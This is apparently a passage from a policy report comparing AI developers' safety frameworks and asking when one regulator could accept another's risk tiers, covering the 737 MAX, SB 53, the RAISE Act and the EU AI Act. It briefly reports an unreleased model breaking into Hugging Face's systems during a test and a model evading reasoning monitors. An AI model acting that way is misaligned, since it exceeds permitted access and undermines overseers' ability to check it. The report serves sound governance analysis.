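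An AI developer's framework could have the same weakness. A government might order a developer to supply its intelligence services with a model without misuse filters, or secrecy law might stop the developer from telling a foreign regulator about a theft of weights. A regulator that examined only the framework would miss both possibilities. Regulators would also have to consider which law makes the framework enforceable. California can penalize a developer that breaks its own published policy, but Congress could override the state law.

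### The 737 MAX

Aviation regulators rely on one another more than most. The country where a manufacturer designs an aircraft certifies the design, and other countries usually examine selected parts and accept the rest. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX 8 in March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepted it the same month. The FAA had itself relied on Boeing employees for certification work, as American law allows.

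The MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down if a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. During development, Boeing raised the amount by which MCAS could move the tail surface in one step from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Some of the safety documents Boeing gave the FAA still described the weaker version. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and faulty readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. A review panel with experts from nine foreign aviation authorities later concluded that the FAA had not been fully aware of how MCAS worked.

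Other regulators stopped deferring to the FAA within days of the second crash. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, the same day the FAA told foreign authorities that it had no basis for a grounding. EASA grounded it on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. EASA then insisted on approving Boeing's changes itself and reviewed the flight controls more widely. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020 and EASA in January 2021, with some conditions of its own. China did not approve the changes until December 2021. The US Congress tightened the rules on delegation, and EASA took a larger part in assessing later Boeing designs, including the 777X.

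The FAA's ability to check Boeing's work had weakened, but foreign regulators could hardly have discovered this by reading American regulations, which still required a thorough safety assessment. They had no warning from the safety record either, since the major American passenger airlines had not had a fatal crash since 2009. Because so many countries relied on the FAA, one mistake spread to all of them. Governments that all relied on one AI institute would take the same risk.

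### Four causes of failure

The withdrawals had different causes, and only one of them would have been clear from comparing the two sides' rules.

| Cause | Case | Had protection become worse? | Where the problem was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | Swiss exchanges | No | In unrelated negotiations |
| Outside law | Safe Harbor, Privacy Shield | No, it was inadequate from the start | In surveillance law |
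| Decay of oversight | Boeing 737 MAX | Yes | In how the FAA supervised Boeing |
| Drift of rules | Credit rating agencies | No, the EU's standard rose | In the rules themselves |

A political withdrawal is not evidence about the recognized party's safety, so a regulator that withdraws recognition should give its reasons. Otherwise other regulators may mistake a political decision for a safety warning. Decay is the most dangerous cause, because it can continue for years while the rules and the results still look good.

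Outsiders already have trouble judging whether oversight inside AI companies has decayed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. A regulator that had accepted OpenAI's tiers would want to know who now applies them, and could not learn that from the framework's text.

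Companies sometimes disclose their own lapses. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and counting the best. It judged that the effect on safety was minimal. The lapses were small, but a foreign regulator learned of them only because Anthropic chose to publish them.

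### How fast AI frameworks change

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy four times in the 134 days after the rewrite of February 2026.

| Version | Took effect | Days since the last version | Main change for a recognizing party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April | 37 | Defines the doubling of AI progress |
| 3.2 | 29 April | 27 | Strengthens outside review |
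| 3.3 | 26 May | 27 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | 43 | Revises the threshold for automated AI research again |

Three of the four revisions changed a threshold, once for novel weapons and twice for automated research. Anthropic says in its changelog that the automated research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Revisions have since slowed, with no new version after July.

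Earlier revisions changed the meaning of existing terms. Until the October 2024 revision, an AI Safety Level could refer to a model or to a set of safeguards, and since then it has referred only to safeguards. The same revision changed what happened when a model reached the threshold for surviving and copying itself without human help. Reaching it had automatically triggered stronger safeguards, but afterwards it prompted only further evaluation and faster preparation of those safeguards. Anyone who had recognized the old tier would have been relying on safeguards that were no longer automatic.

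OpenAI's framework has drifted differently, because the company's practice changed while the text stayed the same. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have reached Critical for cybersecurity. By then, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework. It had already paused some training for two weeks, put its largest planned run on hold, and started to isolate the systems in which models run their own code.

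No new framework followed that autumn. On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical under the existing text. At the end of that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and set comprehensive, evidence-based arguments about risk as a long-term aim. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework for these practices. In November, it rated GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol against the old tiers, according to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The text has therefore not changed since April 2025, while the measures behind it have become much stricter.

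Some of the protection behind the tier may also have weakened. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra, in some tests, at evading monitors that read a model's reasoning. It also saw both new models become worse at resisting jailbreaks and, in response, adjusted what they refuse. Both Astra models are at Critical, so another party would not have learned of these changes from the tier or the text.

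A company can also cross a threshold without any change to its framework. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases this on "what we expect from future models" and the company's overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic says it does not think that model has met the threshold, though it is uncertain. Both can be true because the threshold covers progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed. A regulator that checked only system cards would have missed the change.

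### Which changes should reopen a finding

An equivalence finding on an AI tier depends on where the threshold lies, how much evidence the developer requires, what its safeguards can stop, who checks the developer, and which laws can override the framework. It also depends on the recognizing party's own level of protection. A change should reopen the finding if it could delay or weaken safeguards, or make a failure harder to notice. If a change only tightens the tier, the recognizing party can record it without reopening the finding.

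By this test, version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy would not reopen the equivalence finding. It let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.1 is a harder case. Anthropic described its new definition of "doubling" as a clarification that did not significantly change the substance. But a regulator that had understood the old wording as a doubling of researchers' productivity would find the new threshold harder to reach, so safeguards would start later. A developer's description of a change as minor is not enough to keep the finding in place, because the finding was based on the regulator's understanding of the text.

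Version 3.4 clearly narrowed the threshold, at least for a regulator that had read it more broadly. Suppose AI progress would have fallen to half its usual rate without AI tools, and the tools kept it at the usual rate. The tools would have doubled the pace, but the version 3.4 threshold would still not be met, because progress overall would not have accelerated. Anthropic reasons that such a trend may well continue without speeding up. A regulator worried mainly about dependence on AI research tools might disagree.

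Safeguards can change while a threshold stays the same. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers its third safety level had to withstand. Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 under that level. Anthropic argued that biological misuse was more likely to come from many people getting around the filters than from an employee stealing the weights. That may be right, but a government worried about foreign spies would have had good reason to review any equivalence decision covering that level.

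Reopening an equivalence finding does not have to end in withdrawal. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the usual interval between full evaluations from three months to six, which looks like a weaker rule. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had forced teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly. A regulator might accept that explanation after a brief review.

Findings would need reopening less often if each covered a single tier. The four revisions in 2026 list no change to Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, so a finding limited to that threshold could have remained valid through all four. It would also help to record how far the foreign threshold can rise before the finding fails. If a regulator requires safeguards once a model can complete a 10-hour cyberattack, and a foreign tier requires them at 6 hours, the finding would still hold if the foreign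 threshold rose to 8 hours, but not if it rose to 12.

### Revisions against reviews

Governments have usually taken years to find another system equivalent. The shellfish decision took two and a half years from proposal to final text, about as long as the American clearing-house decision took after ESMA's advice. Anthropic has published eight revisions of its policy since September 2023, or about one every five months. At that rate, it would revise the policy six times during a review of that length, and at its early 2026 pace, 27 times.

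The models change just as quickly. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity in February 2026 and designated one as Critical that September. A regulator that began reviewing the High tier in February would still have been in the first year of its review when OpenAI's best model left that tier.

Frequent revision is partly deliberate. METR lists plans for updating among the common elements of these policies, and a framework that never changed would soon be useless. Reviews can also go faster. In its 2017 assessments of European medicine inspectors, the FDA recognized eight countries within eight months. A regulator could shorten later reviews by checking only what had changed. Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison with each revision since version 3.0, so a specialist could probably find a changed threshold within a day.

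However, the marked-up text leaves out some things that matter. Anthropic's detailed plans for safeguards are in a separate roadmap, which it can change without a new version of the policy. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 19 October 2026 the company removed a goal for testing its own filters after meeting it early. That change was good news, but Anthropic could make a less welcome one in the same way.

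A regulator might also get very little notice. Anthropic promises to publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, so there could be no warning at all. It generally reports departures from its described safeguards in its next risk report, which comes out every three to six months. A weakened filter could therefore go unreported for six months even if Anthropic knew about it. The gap in its biological classifiers lasted eleven months because nobody had noticed it.

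## Recognition clauses already in AI frameworks and laws

No regulator appears to have declared one developer's AI tier equivalent to another's. But several companies and lawmakers have written clauses under which one party changes what it does based on its judgment of another's safety rules or safeguards. OpenAI may weaken its safeguards if a rival's are worse, Anthropic promises to match its rivals in certain circumstances, and California may let developers follow a federal reporting rule in place of its own.

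### Relaxing safeguards because of a rival

Three developers' frameworks contain clauses that depend on what other parties do.

| Clause | What the developer compares | Who decides | Evidence required | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, marginal risk | A rival's safeguards with its own | Its leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Rigorous confirmation | Weaker safeguards for one capability |
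| Google DeepMind, risk acceptance | Other models' abilities, safeguards and security with its own | An internal governance body | None specified | Release, or less security than it recommends |
| Anthropic, marginal risk | Rivals' abilities and safeguards with its own | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | An analysis of the competition in its risk report | Continued development despite high risk across the industry |
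| Anthropic, Appendix A | Rivals' overall risk reduction with its own | Anthropic | Strong evidence about its rivals | Delay until it matches them |
| Anthropic, model weights | Whether another party is bound by a credible safety regime | Not stated | Not stated | Less security against that party |

OpenAI's clause applies when another developer has a model that meets OpenAI's definition of High or Critical capability, whatever that developer calls the tier, but lacks comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can confirm this, it may lower the safeguards it requires for that capability. To do so, it must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, sharing information to support that claim.

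Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's filters block 99 of every 100 requests for help with a biological weapon, while an equally capable rival model's filters block 60. OpenAI could argue that attackers will use the rival's model, so lowering its own rate to 70 would add little risk. Its filters would still be better than the rival's. A third developer with the same clause could then make the same argument. The clause keeps OpenAI's safeguards stronger than those of the least careful company with a comparable model, but possibly only slightly.

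The clause is harder to use when the two developers rely on different kinds of safeguards. If OpenAI used filters and the rival vetted its customers, OpenAI would struggle to show that its own protection was greater, so it would have to keep its safeguards unchanged.

OpenAI can also take other companies' safeguards into account without meeting the three conditions. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards for a release are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose, using public evidence of how those companies protect them. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore help make OpenAI's look sufficient, and OpenAI would not have to show that it remained more protective than the rival. It does promise to publish the reasoning behind major releases.

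Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) allows a similar comparison in ordinary release decisions. When deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, the company may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. It reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. Version 3.1 replaced version 3.0 in April and added a lower set of tiers for significant but not severe harm.

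Google DeepMind can also accept less security than it recommends for a tier if that level matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models. OpenAI, by contrast, must keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's. Google DeepMind does not promise to announce when it accepts the lower level.

For models that can speed up or automate AI research, Google DeepMind does not list other companies' safeguards among its deployment factors, probably because a model that sabotages work inside Google is just as dangerous when a rival's model could do the same. The security comparison still applies to these models.

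*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, describes the new version as an improvement but finds that it still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. This is a particular weakness when the company assesses rivals' safeguards, because it benefits from rating them low.

Anthropic requires more explanation and sometimes more approvals. If it concludes that the industry is imposing a high level of risk, and justifies going ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, its risk report must compare its models' abilities and safeguards with its competitors'. The report must also explain how much the comparison influenced the decision and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this justification plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the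 report.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published the day the 2026 rewrite was released, Karnofsky (2026) points out that earlier versions of the policy also warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones.

### Promises to match a rival

Appendix A of Anthropic's policy can require the company to strengthen its safeguards when a rival has good ones. Its two firmest promises concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. These promises may already matter, because Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met that threshold, although it did not think Claude Mythos 5.2 had crossed it.

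If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control. It will delay development and release as needed until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

The other promise applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors who have such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that the model is safe. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, as far as it can tell, and delay until it does.

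The condition that all competitors be safe is hard to meet. If four companies are close to developing a highly capable model and three of them protect it well, the fourth company's carelessness is enough to release Anthropic from its promise to match the others. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in situations its promises do not cover, but it does not commit to doing so.

Under a weaker promise, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up if even one competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at comparable or lower cost. It will not necessarily delay a release. OpenAI's new monitoring of training could be such a safeguard if it were much better than Anthropic's and Anthropic could build something similar for about the same cost.

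Developers publish little about how well their safeguards work, which affects OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses in opposite ways. OpenAI's marginal-risk clause lets it relax its safeguards only if it can confirm that a rival's protection is worse, so without evidence its safeguards stay in place. Anthropic has to match its competitors only if it has strong evidence that their protection is good, so the same lack of evidence means it doesn't have to match them. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which scenario applies. It hopes other developers will invest in demonstrating their safety to outsiders, which would make the promises easier to trigger.

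Anthropic's recommendation on model weights concerns trust between whole regimes. For AI that can automate research, Anthropic recommends that developers defend their weights against the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible, industry-wide safety regime. Parties bound by the regime would not need to treat one another as threats.

If only two countries' intelligence services could break into a developer's systems and one of them joined the regime, the developer could base its security on the other's abilities. That could save a great deal of money, but a country could join and keep spying, and Anthropic does not explain how anyone would establish that the regime was credible. The dangerous mistake here is overrating the other party, because the developer would lower its defences against a thief, whereas under the clauses about rivals' safeguards it is underrating the other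 party.

### Federal reporting rules in place of state ones

The equivalence clause in California's SB 53 covers only incident reports (*California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA database of AI laws, 2025). Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative if its purpose is to deal with catastrophic risk and its reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than," California's. The federal document does not have to require any report to California.

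A developer that wants to use the alternative declares this to the office. It then complies with California's reporting rules as long as it follows the federal standard. If it fails to follow that standard, it violates California law and faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Otherwise voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on a developer that chose it.

The office must revoke a designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies. This addresses the problem of rules changing over time, which led the EU to withdraw its decisions on credit rating agencies, but SB 53 sets no schedule for checking whether a standard still qualifies.

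Even comparing reporting rules takes judgement. California's critical safety incidents include cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Suppose a federal rule required reports within five days but covered only deaths and injuries. Reports would arrive sooner, but deception that hurt no one would not have to be reported. The office would have to decide whether faster reporting made up for the narrower coverage.

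New York's RAISE Act contains an almost identical clause, as the wording in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* shows. According to the law firm Davis Polk, an office within the state's Department of Financial Services will approve the federal standards. Cooley notes that a developer using this route must send New York copies of its federal reports, and must do so at the same time as it files them, according to PolicyRisk's bill summary. New York therefore still receives the information when it accepts a federal standard, whereas California may receive nothing.

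New York also has a shorter deadline, 72 hours, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A federal rule with a seven-day deadline would be stricter than California's but looser than New York's, so California could designate it but New York probably could not. Both clauses cover only federal rules, so a developer that reports to one state cannot use them to satisfy the other.

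Illinois will require annual audits, which could give the other states useful evidence. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards. California could use such an audit as evidence that a developer follows its framework, but not that the framework protects people well enough.

California and New York can recognize federal reporting rules because each state has its own reporting rules to compare them with, including a deadline in hours or days. Neither state has its own risk tiers, so each would have to choose a standard for comparison before it could declare a federal or foreign tier equivalent.

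SB 53 also contains a mechanism for harmonization. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of covered models and developers. It must align these definitions with any federal definition as far as the law's purposes allow.

### If Congress replaces the state laws

A federal law could displace California's rules without meeting the state's test for equivalence, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Suppose Congress required incident reports within 30 days and barred states from setting their own deadlines. California could not designate the federal rule as equivalent, because 30 days is longer than SB 53's 15-day deadline, but the state deadline would no longer apply.

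SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. A foreign regulator that relied on California to enforce a developer's framework would need to know about such contracts, which might be secret.

The Trump administration wants one federal law to replace the many state ones. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* describes how the president's executive order on AI could be used against state laws, for example by having the Federal Trade Commission challenge them as interference with interstate commerce, though a court would still have to agree.

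California's law is the obvious model for a national one. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three state laws already form a de facto national standard because the leading developers operate everywhere. Ziosi and colleagues hope that California's experience will inform federal policy.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) opposes copying SB 53 into federal law unchanged. States can amend their laws quickly, but Congress can take years even to make a change that is generally agreed on. The group wants any federal law to let an agency adjust which developers are covered, which parts of a framework are required and which incidents count. Without that power, a federal standard could fall behind the frameworks it governs, as the pace of Anthropic's revisions suggests.

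### Three routes in European law

The EU's Code of Practice lets a developer use its assessment of one model to reduce the work of assessing another. For each risk, the developer chooses a reference model that has an acceptable level of risk and that it knows well enough to compare. The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and the developer knows of no difference in its abilities, behaviour or safeguards that would increase the risk. The developer must also leave a margin for uncertainty. It can then skip the independent outside evaluation of that risk. OpenAI lists "similarly safe or safer" status as one reason not to update a model's safety report.

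Suppose a company had fully assessed a model that solved 60 percent of the tasks on a hacking benchmark. A smaller version that solved 45 percent could qualify, but a model that solved 75 percent could not, even if it had better filters. The Code thus avoids the hardest question in recognizing tiers, which is how much extra protection makes up for extra ability.

The reference model can come from another company only if the developer has enough information about its design, abilities and safeguards. Getting that information is realistic for a model with published weights but hardly possible for a competitor's closed model, so most companies will probably compare their models with their own earlier ones.

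Article 55 of the AI Act comes closer to an equivalence procedure for whole frameworks. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance" if they follow neither the Code nor a European standard. Providers have to make the case, much as exporters do under the WTO's food agreement, and the Commission assesses it. The Act does not specify how much protection is adequate, so the Code will probably serve as the benchmark.

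Article 39 resembles the EU-US agreement of 1998. If a foreign country has an agreement with the EU, its testing and certification bodies can do the work of the EU's own approved bodies, provided they meet the same requirements or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. The preamble to the Act also encourages the Commission to pursue mutual recognition agreements.

But Article 39 does not cover general-purpose models. The approved bodies certify certain "high-risk" AI systems, such as some that identify people from their faces. The Commission supervises providers of general-purpose models directly under a different chapter, and no outside body issues a certificate. Britain's AISI therefore could not use Article 39 to become a European certifier of GPT-6.2 Astra, however good its tests were. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so foreign institutes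 are more likely to gain a role by meeting the criteria it is developing for evaluators.

### One document for two laws

Companies have started to handle the overlap between laws themselves. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May 2026, serves as both its framework under California law and the public summary of its framework under the European Code. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that its Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

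OpenAI mostly combines the Californian and European requirements. Its "systemic risks" cover both the catastrophic risks in Californian law and the systemic risks in European law. They include harmful manipulation, such as covert campaigns to influence elections, which is a category in the Code but not one of the dangers in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI uses "loss of control", another European category, to cover California's concern with AI conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. OpenAI's report on each model has a different name under each law.

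SB 53 and OpenAI's definition both use a figure of more than 50 people, but SB 53 counts serious injuries as well as deaths, while OpenAI's refers to "fatalities". An attack that killed 10 people and seriously injured 60 would meet SB 53's figure but not OpenAI's. OpenAI lists its figure only as an example of severe harm, so its definition may still cover such an attack, but a regulator would have to ask whether it does.

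The gap is larger on the European side. OpenAI has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation. It calls that category exploratory and thinks it can handle it better by monitoring use after release. The Code requires measurable tiers. The fuller version of its framework that OpenAI gives the Commission may contain them, or OpenAI may have to persuade the Commission that monitoring is enough.

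METR (2025) published a template that any developer can adapt. It draws mainly on the Code's safety chapter, and to a lesser extent on SB 53 and METR's comparison of company policies. METR warns that the template may not fully comply with the rules, and does not believe it reduces risks to acceptable levels. A developer could therefore cover every heading two laws require and still provide too little protection under both. Documents like these help a regulator find the passage that addresses its requirement, but the regulator still has to judge whether that passage is adequate.

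### Government positions in late 2026

Most governments that want international rules are asking for common standards. On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing before release and assessment by qualified outside experts (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI crossed agreed thresholds.

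All members would have to share those thresholds, but each country could keep its own tiers and use the thresholds only as an alarm. The signatories also want countries in every region to have access to trusted evaluation. Many countries cannot test frontier models themselves, so they would have to rely on someone else's tests.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, so the statement lacks the two countries where most leading developers are based. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November President Trump told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The EU hopes that the Democrats' victory in both houses of Congress will make a global agreement more likely, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The EU is pursuing an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

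Three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers have urged EU leaders to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Their open letter also asks the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, because the most demanding obligations in European law rest on providers' own declarations. Other governments would have little reason to rely on a European finding based only on a company's own account.

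On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The independent checks come closest to recognition, because other countries could use AISI's results without first agreeing on tiers, as long as companies keep giving AISI access to their models.

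## A worked equivalence decision for two tiers

Several AI frameworks let a developer react to a rival's safeguards, but none gives a method for deciding whether two tiers protect people equally well. This section illustrates that decision with a hypothetical regulator and the actual wording of the companies' tiers.

### When one tier can stand in for another

Framework A can stand in for framework B at a given tier if it meets two requirements. A has to flag every model that B would flag, early enough for safeguards to be in place when B would require them. For each of those models, A's safeguards also have to reach B's level of protection. In symbols:

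F(B) ⊆ F(A), and r(m) ≤ L for every model m in F(B)

F(A) and F(B) are the sets of models that frameworks A and B flag, r(m) is the risk that model m still poses under A's safeguards, and L is the most risk B accepts.

Suppose frameworks A and B classify the same ten invented models. A flags models 1 to 6, and B flags models 1 to 4. A regulator that uses B can consider accepting A, because A flags every model that B does, but a regulator that uses A cannot accept B, because models 5 and 6 would reach the public without the safeguards A requires. Better safeguards in B would not change this, since B never applies them to those two models.

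A framework can flag more models than another and still be unable to replace it. If B flagged models 1, 2, 3 and 7, A would still have the longer list but would miss model 7, so neither framework could replace the other.

The second requirement can fail even if the first holds. Suppose B accepts up to $1 billion of added harm a year per model. A's safeguards leave $300 million a year for each of models 1 to 3 but $1.4 billion for model 4. If the regulator can say in advance what distinguishes models like the fourth, it could accept A on condition that developers add a safeguard for them. If B has no stated limit, the regulator can use the WTO committee's "same effect" rule and compare the risk left under A's safeguards with the risk left under B's.

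Ten models are also weak evidence. B flagged only four of them, so only those four test the first requirement. If A's tests really missed one in five of the models B flags, A would still catch all four about 41 percent of the time. To be 95 percent confident that A misses fewer than one in ten, the regulator would have to see it catch 29 out of 29. Developers have probably not built that many unrelated models near any one threshold, so the regulator also has to judge the wording of the tiers and the quality of the tests.

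### The lower biological tier

Suppose the regulator has adopted OpenAI's High tier for biological and chemical weapons as its own rule. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each ask it to accept their tier for known weapons instead. Google DeepMind has two candidate tiers. Its critical level covers help that increases expected harm at severe scale. Its lower "tracked" level covers a material risk of attacks that cause "significant but not severe harm".

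As under the Codex guidelines for food, the regulator starts with the purpose of its own rule. Its record might look like this:

| Step | Anthropic's tier | Google DeepMind's tiers | Evidence the regulator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Matches | Match, and also cover nuclear and radiological weapons | Published frameworks |
| Trigger | Misses models that help make a weapon but not use it | Critical level may start too late, tracked level may start early enough | Published wording, then confidential classifications of the same models |
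| Test evidence | Unclear | Unclear | Confidential results and test settings |
| Safeguards | Plausible | Plausible at the critical level, less so at the tracked level | Published descriptions, then confidential filter tests and a security inspection |
| Decision | Refuse for now | Refuse for now | |

The purposes are similar. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that six member companies, including these three, had set slight variations of the same biological threshold. A model crosses it if it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. The Forum left open what "significant" means, so companies with the same purpose can still flag different models.

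Anthropic's application fails on the wording of its threshold, which, unlike OpenAI's, also requires help with deploying the weapon. If the regulator's rule were Anthropic's threshold instead, OpenAI's tier would flag nearly every model the rule covers. It might miss a model that helped a group steal a finished weapon and release it, since Anthropic's wording covers obtaining a weapon as well as creating one.

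The application might have passed in May 2025, when the threshold that the Frontier Model Forum listed for Anthropic covered "obtaining, producing, or deploying" weapons. Help with production alone would have met that threshold. Anthropic could close the gap by promising the regulator to treat help with creation as sufficient, much as American clearing houses changed their rulebooks to satisfy the EU. The promise might require little extra work, because Anthropic already protects models that it cannot show to be below the threshold.

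Google DeepMind's baseline, a world without generative AI, is close to OpenAI's. But Google DeepMind's critical level depends on severe expected harm, and Google called its estimates of such harm highly uncertain in its report on Gemini 3 Pro. A model that helped novices make a toxin likely to kill a few dozen people might reach High under OpenAI's framework but fall below Google DeepMind's critical level.

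The tracked level would be more likely to catch that model. However, Google DeepMind requires a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) only at the critical level, and recommends a specific security level only there. The tracked level therefore comes closer to meeting the first requirement but may not meet the second.

The companies also collect different evidence. OpenAI tests whether a model gives useful information at five stages of making a weapon, from idea to release, and whether it can use tools, for example to order materials online. Anthropic relies partly on its trials of attack plans, and its policy does not specify in advance which tests are decisive. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the critical and tracked levels separately and includes outside testing.

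These differences matter because an attack succeeds only if every stage does. Suppose an attacker has an 80 percent chance of planning an attack correctly, a 10 percent chance of completing the laboratory work and a 20 percent chance of delivering the weapon, which gives an overall chance of 1.6 percent. A model that guaranteed a correct plan would raise the overall chance to 2 percent, while one that raised the chance of completing the laboratory work to 40 percent would raise it to 6.4 percent. A framework that tested only planning could flag the first model and miss the second, which is far more dangerous.

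OpenAI and Anthropic have both used the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures practical laboratory knowledge. Anterola and colleagues report that the best models score about 52 percent on it and human experts about 22 percent, so a rule based on expert performance would no longer separate the leading models. They found no agreed test of whether AI can help prepare a biological agent for use or deliver it, although Anthropic's threshold depends on deployment of the agent.

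The regulator would know least about the safeguards. Anthropic promises filters at least as robust as its first set, called Constitutional Classifiers. OpenAI sets a measure and a required level for each safeguard, but can redact or summarize both when it publishes. None of the three frameworks commits to a figure for how many misuse attempts the filters must stop. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that the framework's safeguard sections do not say how much assurance OpenAI needs that the safeguards work.

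The companies hold more detail than they publish. The public version of Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the company's protections meet its own standard, but leaves out proprietary details and information that could help attackers. The regulator would need the full report to estimate how much risk remains.

The regulator would therefore refuse both applications for now and say what could change its decision. Anthropic would have to make its promise about the trigger, classify the same older models as OpenAI, and hand over its full safeguards report. Google DeepMind would have to supply the same evidence and apply its critical-level safety case and security to models at the tracked level. In the meantime, the regulator could treat as High any model that either company places at its main threshold for biological or chemical weapons, unless the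 company placed it there because it could help someone obtain a finished weapon.

### The Critical cyber tier

In another invented case, the regulator adopts OpenAI's Critical tier for cyberattacks, and Anthropic asks it to accept the Responsible Scaling Policy instead. The policy has no cyber threshold, so F(A) is empty, while F(B) contains at least the two Astra models. The first requirement fails however good Anthropic's safeguards are. The restrictions Anthropic placed on Claude Mythos Preview do not change this, because Anthropic could have dropped them without breaking the policy.

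Comparing existing models in July 2026 would not have revealed the problem. OpenAI had not yet placed any model at Critical, so a policy with no cyber tier had missed no models at that level. The requirement therefore has to cover possible models as well as existing ones. The reverse finding, that OpenAI's Critical tier catches every model Anthropic's cyber tier would catch, is true but worthless, because Anthropic has no cyber tier to catch any.

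Anthropic could apply again with its Frontier Compliance Framework, which does have cyber tiers. Google DeepMind's single cyber tier would pass the first requirement if, as seems likely, any model that could attack hardened targets by itself would also add severe expected harm. It would probably fail the second, because Google DeepMind recommends only the security level it calls 2+ for that tier. It says higher levels are probably not worthwhile because automated defences and social adaptation would limit the damage from a stolen model. OpenAI's Critical tier, by contrast, can halt development.

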